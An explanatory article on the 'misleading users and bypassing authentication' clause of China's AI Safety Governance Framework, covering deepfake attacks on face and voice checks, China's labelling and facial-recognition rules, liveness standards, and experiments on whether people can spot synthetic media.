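# Misleading users and bypassing authentication: a risk in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

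## What the framework says about misleading users and bypassing authentication

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese policy document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and proposes measures against them. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards, wrote the Framework. It issued version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. In version 1.0, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), clause 3.2.1(b) has the heading "Risks of confusing facts, misleading users, and bypassing authentication". The clause covers both the danger that people may fail to notice that a picture or a conversation partner is artificial and the danger that synthetic faces and voices may get through automatic identity checks.

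### Who wrote the Framework, and what force it has

TC260 is formally a committee of the Standardization Administration of China, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place it under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, which has guided the framework. Their analysis for the Carnegie Endowment covers version 2.0, which TC260 released jointly with the national computer emergency response centre. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 list research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

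None of the three versions is binding, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring clause 3.2.1(b). *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a law firm's briefing, describes version 1.0 as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. Sheehan and Singer say the same of version 2.0. In a China Central Television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products.

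The Framework is voluntary, but Chinese regulators tend to build on such documents. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is also voluntary, and expect China to turn its framework into technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry out the Framework, and standards on labelling AI content have since taken effect. Some binding law is older than the Framework, including 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the CAC's provisions on "deep synthesis" (the Chinese legal term for generating or altering media with algorithms such as deep learning), which came into force on 10 January 2023.

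### Deepfakes, face checks and liveness detection

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that convincingly shows a person doing or saying something they did not. The software learns the target's features from existing pictures or recordings. A face-swapping program puts the target's face on a moving performer, and a voice-cloning program reads out any sentence in the target's voice. According to 杨 (2026) in *有图有真相？*, a China Youth Daily commentary, a small amount of public material is enough to forge a face, a voice and even habits of speech. *Artificial illusion*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists identity fraud and misinformation among the technology's consequences.

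Authentication means checking that a person is who they claim to be. In face authentication, software converts a photograph of the user into a string of numbers, called a template, and stores it at enrolment. At each later login, it converts the new camera image in the same way and computes a similarity score, *s*, between the result and the template. It accepts the person if *s* reaches a threshold, *τ*, that the operator has chosen. A higher *τ* rejects more impostors but also more legitimate users. Voice authentication follows the same steps with features of the speaker's voice.

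The score measures only resemblance, so a good deepfake of the account holder may score as high as the real face, and then no choice of *τ* will separate the two. Operators therefore add liveness detection, which tests whether the face or voice comes from a live person present at that moment. Some tests require an action, such as turning the head or reading out random digits. Others run in the background and check for signs of a fake, such as screen glare, a face without depth, or the sound of a loudspeaker.

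Attackers can try to get past these tests in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show or play something false to the camera or microphone, such as a video on a phone held up to the lens. In an injection attack, they replace the device's signal with false data, often using software that the login app treats as a camera. Checking for screen glare doesn't catch an injected video, because no screen was in front of the lens. An attacker can also follow an instruction to turn their head while a program swaps their face for another in real time.

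### The wording of clause 3.2.1(b)

The clause is three sentences long in the official English text, which TC260 supplied. It begins by saying that if AI systems and their outputs lack clear labels, users can find it hard to tell whether they are dealing with AI and where content came from. For example, someone typing to a shop's help desk may not know whether a person or a program is replying, while someone looking at a photograph in a news feed may not know its origin. Both can happen without anyone intending harm. The shop may not have thought to mention that its help desk is a program, and the photograph may have lost its caption as people reposted it.

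As a result, according to the framework, users become less able to determine whether information is authentic, and they misjudge or misunderstand it. In practice, the origin of information is less closely tied to its truth than this suggests. An AI-written summary can be accurate, and a real photograph can illustrate a false story. Even a perfect label would show readers only how something was produced, and they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

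TC260 adds that highly realistic AI-generated images, audio and video may get around existing identity checks, such as facial and voice recognition, and make them ineffective. Unlike the risk of misleading users, this one is not tied to missing labels. It does involve someone who means harm, and such a person has no reason to label the fake. Even if the file contained a machine-readable label, a camera filming a screen would pick up only the picture. Unlike a misled user, who has at least seen the misleading content, an account holder whose face someone has forged may see nothing until the money or data is gone.

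TC260 writes that synthetic media "may" defeat authentication checks, but does not say how often this happens, which systems are vulnerable or what an attack costs. It does not distinguish presentation attacks from injection attacks, and it does not mention liveness detection.

In the framework's English text, "identity verification" and "authentication" refer to the same process, while "authenticity", used one sentence earlier, is a property of information. "Facial recognition" is broader than authentication because it also covers searching a database for a stranger's face, where nobody has claimed an identity. "Voice recognition" must here mean recognising the speaker, since converting speech to text does not check anyone's identity. Authentication also differs from authorisation, which determines what a person may do once the system has accepted their identity. An attacker who passes authentication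 with someone else's face gains whatever permissions that person's account has.

Some frauds don't fit neatly into either half of the clause. An employee who pays an invoice after seeing a manager's faked face on a video call has authenticated the manager by eye. No software checked the face against a stored template, so a better face-matching system at the login page would not have helped. TC260's sentence on authentication refers to "mechanisms", which suggests automatic ones, so the employee is better counted among the people whom AI content misleads.

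### How the clause differs from its neighbours

In version 1.0, TC260 separates risks inherent in AI from risks that arise in its use, and divides the second group into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Clause 3.2.1(b) covers one of the five cyberspace risks. The other four are harmful content, internal data that staff type into AI tools, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and security flaws that pass from a foundation model (a general model that others build on) to the products based on it.

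Clause 3.2.1(a), on content safety, covers harms from the content itself, namely falsehood, discrimination, leaked private data, infringement, and threats to national and ideological security. An accurate AI-written weather report raises no problem under this clause, but it falls under 3.2.1(b) if it has no label. Clause 3.2.3(b), on cognitive warfare, adds a political purpose. TC260 again lists fake images, audio and video, along with social media bots that gain power over public discussion, and connects them with interference in other countries' affairs. A fabricated video of a minister could fall under 3.2.1(a) for its falsehood, 3.2.1(b) for its hidden origin, and 3.2.3(b) for the campaign behind it.

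The authentication danger resembles one of the inherent risks, adversarial attacks, which TC260 describes in 3.1.1(f). In these attacks, someone crafts an input that makes an AI model give a wrong output. Face recognition relies on an AI model, but a deepfake shown to a login camera defeats it in a different way. An adversarial input, such as a specially printed pattern on a pair of glasses, makes the software find a likeness that a human observer would not see. A deepfake contains a real likeness, so the matching software works as its makers intended, and training it to resist adversarial inputs would not by itself solve the problem.

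Version 1.0 has no clear place for fraud, an obvious use for a forged face. TC260 lists phishing and social engineering among the cyberattacks in 3.2.1(d), but its entry on crime, 3.2.2(b), lists terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs.

### Which remedies version 1.0 offers

Version 1.0 ends with a table in which TC260 matches each risk with technical measures and broader governance measures. For clause 3.2.1(b), the only technical measure is 4.2.1(a), a protection mechanism that keeps a model from being interfered with or tampered with while it runs, so that its outputs stay reliable. This fits the risk poorly, because an image generator can produce unlabelled pictures without any tampering, and a deepfake can fool a face-recognition model without altering it. One could stretch "interfered" to include false input, which the wording does not exclude, and the operator of a face check would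 then be expected to keep forged faces out. But TC260 matches the same measure with content safety, cyberattacks and inherited security flaws, so it looks more like a general precaution than an answer to deepfakes.

Section 5.2 addresses the labelling danger much better. In it, TC260 calls for digital certificates that mark AI systems serving the public, and for standards on explicit and implicit labels. Explicit labels are ones that users can see or hear. Implicit labels are machine-readable and sit in the file's data, where users do not readily notice them. TC260 wants requirements for both to cover creation, transmission and distribution, so that users can judge where information comes from and how far to trust it. A certificate would help the person typing to the help desk, and a label would help the person looking at the photograph. The closing table links this system to clause 3.2.1(b),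 but only loosely, because all the application risks share one list of governance measures. The table places a separate instruction to label outputs clearly, in 4.1.3(a), beside software defects and backdoors.

The framework addresses detection in one line, 4.2.3(c), where TC260 asks for more research on technology for testing AI-generated content and gives cognitive warfare as the reason. Similar technology could check the input to a login camera, but TC260 does not mention that use.

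TC260's most useful advice against forged faces is in 6.3(d), which recommends multi-factor authentication and strong passwords to users of AI in key sectors: government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health. Multi-factor authentication combines different kinds of evidence, such as a face and a physical key, so a copy of the face alone is not enough to log in. TC260 recommends these measures for account security in general and does not mention faces or voices. Customers can turn on a second factor only if the provider offers one. In 6.4, TC260 instead reminds general users to be mindful of cybersecurity risks.

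TC260 named the authentication danger in version 1.0 but gave the companies that run face and voice checks no specific remedy for it. It did not ask them to test for liveness, protect the camera feed against injection, try out their systems on deepfakes or require a second factor. Its general advice to AI service providers still applies, because face recognition is an AI service. Providers should assess how well their products withstand attacks (6.2(g)), monitor risks in real time (6.2(f)) and report security incidents (6.2(h)). A conscientious bank could derive a deepfake test from this advice, but it would have to work out for itself which attacks to try and what counts as a pass.

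杨, writing two years after version 1.0, is more direct, saying that operators should stop treating one face or one stretch of voice as sufficient proof in financial transactions, account logins and identity checks. 杨 says they should also add multi-factor authentication and detection of abnormal behaviour. This makes whoever runs the check responsible, which seems right because neither the account holder nor the maker of a legitimate image generator can see when someone submits a forged face at login.

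### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

TC260 kept the framework's overall structure in version 2.0 and refined its parts, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European standardisation project in China. It added a category of derivative risks, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on an application's setting, level of intelligence and scale. The grades could matter for authentication because a regulator could set stricter requirements for systems with higher grades. A face check that guards payments for millions of people would presumably rank above one at a gym door.

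SESEC reports that TC260 also rewrote the whole safety guidelines section for version 2.0, organizing it by the stages of an AI system's life. Version 1.0 had organized the guidelines by audience, so multi-factor authentication appeared as advice for users in key sectors.

Most of what Sheehan and Singer single out as new in 2.0 concerns employment, weapons and loss of human control, which are not closely related to clause 3.2.1(b). An exception is the warning that open-source foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". A criminal who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out the labels that a commercial service would add, and no provider can cut them off. That makes labelling a weaker remedy and leaves more of the burden on the systems that receive the fakes. TC260's countermeasure, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying, is to better assess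 how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models.

Sheehan and Singer also note a concern about emotional dependence on humanlike AI. This differs from the risk of misleading users in version 1.0, because a person can grow attached to a chatbot while knowing that it is a program. They judge that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. If so, this may help explain why labelling moved so quickly from the Framework into standards, since labels make content easier to trace for any purpose.

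Version 3.0 shifts the focus to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), again records the CAC's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins its application risks with agents and continues with embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Both categories include new forms of mistaken and stolen identity.

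Section 2.2.1(a) concerns the identity of software agents. TC260 writes that when operators manage identities or permissions badly, the results can include hijacked credentials, impersonation and excessive authority, and that agents may then use tools beyond their remit, carry out sensitive operations or access resources without permission. An agent usually proves its identity with a digital key or token rather than a face or voice, so liveness detection, which checks for a live person, doesn't help. Protection depends on how operators issue credentials, limit what each one permits and revoke them.

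Clause 2.2.2(c) of version 3.0, on contact between people and robots, is closer to the earlier concern about misled users. TC260 lists mistaken identity, emotional dependence and manipulation as effects of humanlike design, with psychological harm among the possible results. In version 1.0 the confusion came from a missing label, whereas here it comes from the design itself, and a label may do little to undo the impression that a humanlike body and manner create. Clause 2.2.2(a) also mentions false signals and interference with sensors, which resemble an injection attack on a login camera but cause a robot to misread its surroundings.

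On remedies, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an account on the national radio broadcaster's website, describes a push to build capacity in safety testing, content identification and traceability. It also quotes Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, who says that contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails still lack regular professional testing. That account, 新华网's notice and the excerpts from Wen's television interview that China Daily published do not mention face and voice checks, so they do not show what version 3.0 sets out for the companies that run them.

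## What China's binding rules require on synthetic content and face recognition

China regulates companies that make synthetic media, and platforms that carry it, in much more detail than companies that run face checks. The provisions on deep synthesis came first, in January 2023, followed by measures on labelling and on facial recognition in 2025. Higher fines, new content rules and a draft cybercrime law came in 2026.

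### The deep synthesis provisions

The CAC issued the deep synthesis provisions together with the industry and public security ministries. Most of the duties apply to providers, meaning any organisation or person that offers a deep synthesis service. Some also apply to "technical supporters", who supply the technology for these services (Article 23).

A provider must verify its users' identities (Article 9). It can do so through a mobile number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service, and it must not let unverified users publish. It must also review users' inputs and the system's outputs, by software or by hand (Article 10), and its internal rules must cover telecom and online fraud (Article 7).

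Article 14 protects the person whose face or voice a user wants to edit. A company that offers such editing must remind the user to inform that person and obtain their separate consent. The article doesn't require the company to ask for proof that the user has done this, so a malicious user can ignore the reminder. Article 15 also requires companies that supply tools for generating or editing faces and voices to carry out a security assessment or hire a specialist body to do it.

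Article 16 requires providers to add a technical mark that doesn't interfere with use to everything their services generate or edit, and to keep logs. Article 17 also requires a prominent label where the public might otherwise be confused. It covers chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic and imitated voices, face generation and face swapping, immersive simulated scenes, and other services that generate or significantly alter information. For anything outside this list, the provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

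The first half of clause 3.2.1(b) draws heavily on these articles. Article 17 already addresses the concern about confusion, and the technical mark and the prominent label correspond to what TC260 later called implicit and explicit labels. The clause's warning about authentication has no precedent in the provisions. They require deep synthesis companies to check their users' identities, but they set no standard for how well those checks, or anyone else's, must withstand a forged face.

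### The labelling measures and the mandatory standard

Article 17 did not specify how large a label should be or where it should go. On 14 March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies filled that gap with the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, supplies the technical details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

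An explicit label in words must mention both AI and generation or synthesis, as in "AI生成" ("AI-generated"). On an image, the words go along an edge or in a corner, and their height must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side. For text, a small "AI" mark is enough. Audio can carry either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI", though listeners who don't know the convention may not recognize it. In a chat window, the notice must stay on the screen, near the replies or in another suitable place, so someone messaging a shop's help desk should be able to tell that they are talking to an AI.

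Implicit labels go into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored in it (Article 5 of the labelling measures). The CAC also encourages digital watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture or sound itself, but the standard leaves them optional, partly because of cost. In *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the newsletter Geopolitechs reports the bureau head, Yu, as saying that the design reflects what most platforms can manage and afford.

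Software also needs to be able to find the label within a file. TC260 consulted on a practice guide for image files in June and July 2025 and adopted it on 28 August, four days before the labelling rules took effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*, the guide covers common formats such as JPEG, PNG and HEIC and uses an existing metadata system, XMP, with TC260's own namespace. The consultation draft also included worked examples for Android, iOS and common programming languages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods*.

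### From generation to upload

Suppose someone uses a commercial app to put a colleague's face on a dancer and posts the video. The app's operator verifies the user's identity and reminds them to obtain the colleague's consent. The operator must also put a label at an edge or corner of the video's opening frame. The label must stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal speed, and if the video is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, its characters must be at least 54 pixels tall. The downloaded copy must also have the visible label (Article 4 of the labelling measures).

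The user may ask for a copy of the video without the explicit label. Article 9 lets the operator agree if the user agreement makes clear that the user must now label the video and is responsible for how they use it. The operator must then log who received the copy and keep that log for at least six months. This exception covers only explicit labels, so the copy should still contain the metadata.

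A user who uploads a synthetic video must declare it as synthetic (Article 10), and the platform must also check (Article 6). If the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated, the platform adds a notice identifying it as such. If the metadata is missing but the user has made the declaration, the platform adds a notice that the video may be AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it marks the video as suspected AI content. If none of these is present, the platform posts the video without a notice.

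The platform also records its own part in the metadata. For a video that arrives with its metadata intact, the fields in GB 45438-2025 would change as follows:

| Field | What it records | After generation | After upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | AI-generated (1), possibly (2) or suspected (3) | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generating service | The app | The app |
| ProduceID | That service's unique number for the video | App's number | App's number |
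| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the service distributing it | The app | The platform |
| PropagateID | The distributor's unique number for the video | App's number | Platform's number |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Data to protect the content and label from tampering | Optional | Optional |

None of the required fields names the user. To find out who made the video, an investigator would have to take the ProduceID to the app's operator, which should have a verified identity on file. Protection against tampering is optional, so anyone relying on a label without it has to trust whoever last edited the file.

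The deep synthesis provisions already barred people from using technical means to delete, alter or hide labels (Article 18). Article 10 of the labelling measures extends the ban to forging labels and to supplying others with tools or services for such acts. A forged AI label could discredit a genuine recording. The newer ban applies to "malicious" acts, so it is unclear whether it covers someone who accidentally removes a label by cropping a video.

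### What the facial recognition measures say about alternatives

The labelling rules don't cover how a bank should check a face at login. The closest binding rule is the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with the Ministry of Public Security. The measures took effect on 1 June 2025 and mainly concern privacy.

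Under Article 10, an organisation must not make facial recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose. It must also offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses a face check. Other national rules can override this, and Article 10 doesn't specify which.

Giving reluctant customers an alternative to face recognition does not necessarily stop impostors. If an app accepts either a face or a password, someone with a convincing deepfake can choose the face. Multi-factor authentication would require both. One could read the ban on face recognition as the "sole" method as requiring a second factor, but the sentence about people who refuse consent suggests that the ban is meant to give users a choice.

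The security duties in the facial recognition measures concern stored data. Operators must encrypt face data, control access to it and guard against intrusion (Article 14). The data must stay on the recognition device unless a law provides otherwise or the person gives separate consent (Article 8). Preventing leaks leaves forgers with fewer face images to use, although many people's faces are already on social media. The CAC encourages operators to use the state's population database and online identity service, so that fewer companies hold face data (Article 11). None of the 20 articles mentions deepfakes, liveness detection or injection attacks.

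### Standards for resisting forged faces

A national standard addressed forged faces before the Framework existed. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information Security Technology* (2020), numbered GB/T 38671-2020, covers remote face recognition and took effect on 1 November 2020. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory.

The standard has two levels. A basic system must reject at least 99% of static attacks, such as printed photographs, photographs on a phone screen and paper masks, while accepting at least 95% of genuine users. An enhanced system must also detect or prevent spliced or re-filmed video, silicone and resin masks, and videos or 3D models that a computer has synthesised from images of a face. A company can meet the basic level without testing for this last type of attack, which is roughly what a deepfake is.

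How much protection a 99% rejection rate gives depends on how many times an attacker can try. If the forged face matches the account holder's and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing the liveness test, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. In practice the attempts may not be independent, because a fake that works once may work every time. The standard also requires operators to set a limit on failed attempts and decide what happens when someone reaches it.

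At the enhanced level, the system must use digital signatures to authenticate the source of data in transmission. This can stop someone from replacing the video on its way to the server. It doesn't help against an injection attack on the phone, because the app will sign the fake video.

Finance has a more specific, voluntary group standard, T/ZFIDA 0003-2024, which a Beijing fintech industry alliance published on 6 September 2024, three days before version 1.0 of the Framework. Ant Group proposed it, and the drafters include Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Construction Bank. Financial identity services that follow it must check for fake digital faces when they use face recognition. Their detectors must handle still images, talking faces and videos in which a fake face blinks, nods, turns, opens its mouth or follows instructions to gesture. Many liveness tests ask for these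 movements. The drafters also recommend using information from the device, such as motion data, light readings and signatures.

To measure a detector, testers first set its threshold so that a chosen share of genuine faces passes, with 90% as the recommended figure. They then calculate recall, the share of fakes it catches:

*R = TP / (TP + FN)*

Here *TP* is the number of fakes the detector identifies and *FN* the number it misses. At the 90% setting, a detector with excellent recall would still block one genuine face in ten, which few banks would accept at every login. The alliance's standard sets no minimum for *R* and describes its higher grades relative to the leading level in the industry. It also includes an important test of how much accuracy falls when the attacker uses a new method, but makes that test optional.

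Hong Kong regulates its banks separately and gives them more direct advice. In *Good Practices for Countering Deepfake Attacks* (2025), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) tells banks to make sure that their apps take pictures directly from the device's camera, so that nobody can inject a video, and to vary and randomise the movements in liveness tests. ISO's draft standard, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection*, may lead to an international test method that makes results from different detectors comparable.

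### Penalties and new rules in 2026

The deep synthesis provisions, the labelling measures and the facial recognition measures set no fines of their own. They refer to other laws for penalties, and all three name the Cybersecurity Law as part of their legal basis. An amended version of that law took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment raises fines for breaches of cybersecurity obligations and adds an Article 20 on AI, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Fines for failing to remove illegal content also increase, according to a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China’s Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026).

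A platform that leaves an illegal deepfake online therefore risks a larger fine than before. The penalty for a harmless video without a label is less clear, because the labelling measures leave the regulator to find it in another law or rule. Article 20 doesn't settle the matter. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, points out that the article is in a chapter on what the state will support and creates no new binding duties for AI developers.

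On 31 January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published for comment a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law that would go further. Article 41 would require online services and makers of smart devices to look for AI-generated content and label or remove any that is unlabeled. This would cover fakes made with tools that don't add labels, if the fakes can be detected. Companies that neglected this duty could be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases (Article 60).

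The draft would also require telecom, financial and internet companies to verify their customers' identities repeatedly, more often in places and periods with a lot of cybercrime, and again after unusual activity on an account (Article 16). The article doesn't say how they should do this or what attacks the checks must withstand. If companies relied on faces alone, checking more often would not make each check more reliable. Article 63 may do more for victims, since a company that neglected its duties could have to compensate people who lost money through cybercrime as a result, according to its fault.

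Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the bill goes far beyond fighting crime and would entrench censorship and surveillance. Its objections include the stricter real-name rules.

Other additions in 2026 mainly help people judge what they see. China Daily reports that the regulator now requires short-video platforms to show whether a video is fictional, AI-generated, marketing, reposted or personal opinion. The rule covers staged scenes with human actors as well as synthetic ones. According to HKCNA's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026), a news agency report, every episode of an AI-made micro-drama has needed a notice since 1 September 2026. Under a new national customer service standard that also took effect, a company cannot disown a promise on the ground that its chatbot made it.

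Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that, under the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 guidelines, making or distributing a recognisable replica of someone's face or voice without consent infringes that person's rights. This goes further than the reminder in Article 14 of the deep synthesis provisions, because whoever makes the replica is now clearly responsible if consent is missing.

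### What labels can do against an impostor

The main objection to relying on labels is that only people who obey the rules add them. GB 45438-2025 defines a provider as someone who offers generation services to the public. A fraudster who runs an open-source face-swapping program at home isn't offering a service to anyone, so the provider's duties don't apply. Users must declare synthetic content when they publish it, but a fraudster who feeds a fake into a bank's login app publishes nothing. The rules also don't require the bank's software to look for a label, and a video that is injected or filmed from a screen can arrive without its metadata.

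Experts who support the labelling rules also see limits to them. Pan Helin, interviewed about the measures by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, expects AI content to become so realistic that labels alone will not establish what is genuine, and wants detection technology as well. Xin and Wang (2026), two Fudan University researchers, are less hopeful about detection in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* They explain that older detectors looked for flaws such as unnatural edges and inconsistent frames, which better models no longer produce, and that fakes containing genuine material are especially hard to identify. They conclude that labelling at the source and checking by platforms are essential. This works for content from mainstream services, but platforms still have to rely on detection when a fake arrives without a label.

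Under the standard, explicit labels are meant to inform the public and implicit labels to record information about the content, not to secure logins. Most people who make synthetic videos don't intend fraud, and labels keep their videos from misleading viewers by accident. When someone commits a crime with a mainstream app, investigators can use the metadata to trace the operator and then a verified user, and Article 12 of the labelling measures requires providers to share label information for this purpose. The rules also help to assign blame, because users must accept responsibility for an unlabelled copy before they receive it, and maliciously removing a label is a breach that a regulator can establish without proving fraud.

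This is a good defence of labels, but it leaves the face check to other rules. In mainland China, the rules that mention synthetic faces are voluntary. A regulator could make the enhanced level of the 2020 standard compulsory for payments and add a test for injected video.

Chinese scholars have mostly proposed reforms elsewhere in the chain. Liu's (2023) study of face-swapping, *AI换脸技术的应用风险及法律规制*, called for ethical duties on developers, labelling and declaration duties on people who make the videos, stricter review by platforms, and tougher civil and criminal liability. The 2025 measures have since adopted much of what it proposed on labels and platforms. On criminal law, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *AI 换脸行为刑法规制的纠偏*, argue that courts have concentrated on harm to public order and neglected the individual victim. They think China doesn't need new offences, because existing ones would suffice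 if courts punished each separate act of a face-swapper instead of only the gravest.

To deal with fakes that are already spreading, Xin and Wang want platforms to share information so that a video removed from one does not reappear on another. They also want quicker and cheaper procedures for victims, and clearer standards for dividing responsibility among model developers, app makers, platforms and users. They worry most about smaller companies, which may know little about the safety requirements and may bypass protections under pressure to make money. Their proposals do not cover the companies that run face checks.

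## What controlled tests show about people, labels and authentication systems

Labels matter most if people can't recognise synthetic content unaided. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, listeners identified cloned voices only slightly better than chance. Results for faces vary much more, from worse than chance to 85% correct. Most of the evidence on people comes from outside mainland China, although one experiment on labels used Chinese students and one test of voice authentication used Mandarin speakers.

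### Telling synthetic faces from real ones

The highest score comes from a South Korean web experiment reported in Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). In it, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged whether twenty portraits were real or AI-made. The portraits came from a pool of 70 photographs and 140 images made by two generators available in July 2025. Participants were right 85.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. But if the twenty portraits reflected the mix in the pool, answering "AI" every time would score about 67%, which makes the result somewhat less impressive.

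Accuracy also fell with each year of age, by about 0.6 percentage points among phone users and 0.2 among computer users. On a phone, a 65-year-old would therefore score about 24 points lower than a 25-year-old.

Participants in other experiments did much worse. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, they recognised 62% of real photographs as real but only 20% of synthetic faces as synthetic, for an overall score of 41%. The synthetic faces came from ChatGPT, as did half of those in the Korean pool, so the choice of generator can't fully explain the gap. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) scored 54% on portraits. They needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance, and people scrolling through a feed rarely look for that long.

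The researchers' choice of images may be part of the explanation. For *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), raters scored 320 synthetic faces on how artificial they looked, and only 82 reliably looked artificial. People would seem better at spotting fakes in a test that used only those 82 than in one that used the other 238.

The evidence closest to mainland China comes from Taiwan, where participants had modest success that varied with the race of the face, according to *Subjective Face Recognition Ability Is Linked to Objective Face Memory*. Training may help a little. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes an earlier experiment in which accuracy rose from 48.2% to 59% after people studied typical flaws in AI images. But better generators no longer produce many of those flaws, a problem Xin and Wang also raise for automatic detectors.

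### Voices and video

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested the same 172 people on both faces and voices in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. They recruited the participants online, all fluent English speakers aged 18 to 30. Each participant saw 40 faces for 2.75 seconds each and heard 40 voices once each. Half of each set was synthetic, so guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 65.5% on faces and 54.0% on voices.

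Those averages hide how many fakes got through. Participants took 43% of the synthetic faces for real people, compared with 74% of the real faces. For voices the two figures were 49% and 56%, so a clone was almost as likely to pass as a real speaker. Researchers often express this gap as sensitivity:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*H* is the share of real items that people call real, *F* is the share of synthetic items that they call real, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d′* of zero means people cannot tell the two apart. The average *d′* was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. For voices, participants' confident answers were no more accurate than their hesitant ones.

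Fraudsters who imitate a relative or a manager need the listener to recognise the voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, but correctly identified a voice as AI-made only about 60% of the time. The first figure is more worrying because someone who answers a call from a familiar voice isn't usually thinking about whether it is synthetic. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether people judge clones to be more human than real voices, as other researchers had reported for faces, and found no such tendency.

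These results may not apply to Mandarin. Ivory and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-English synthetic speech sounded less realistic because of its speech patterns.

Recent evidence on video is more limited. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which viewers were most accurate on real videos, less accurate on easy deepfakes and least accurate on difficult ones. For *Is this real?*, 1,901 students rated 70 short clips, but the clips came from a collection released in 2020, and face-swapping has improved a great deal since. Neither experiment involved a live call, where a viewer can ask questions but also has to keep up a conversation.

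People are probably worse at spotting fakes in daily life than in these experiments. Ivory and colleagues point out that participants in such experiments know that some items are fake, yet participants in their own study still leaned towards answering "real". Someone who hasn't been warned has less reason to be suspicious.

### What labels change

Labels can help people identify AI-made content they would otherwise miss, but they have only small effects on what people believe. Liu and Lu (2026), in *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, showed 617 Chinese students a short AI-made video about a time-management technique. About half saw a prominent "AI-generated" label in the upper left corner. The label lowered ratings of the video's authenticity by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust or willingness to share.

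Liu and Lu removed participants who gave clearly inconsistent answers about the label, so their experiment mostly measures how a label affects people who have noticed it. We cannot infer from it how many people would notice a label on a busy screen. The video was also harmless, so viewers had little reason to distrust it.

Labels had more effect on posts where an AI-generated image supported a claim. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and intentions to share the post by 0.15 and 0.11. The larger drop in belief would move an average viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. Most people who would believe or share a post without a label would presumably still do so with one.

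Written arguments are harder to discount in this way. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded people, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. By contrast, AI labels lowered perceived accuracy among a nationally representative sample of British adults in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025).

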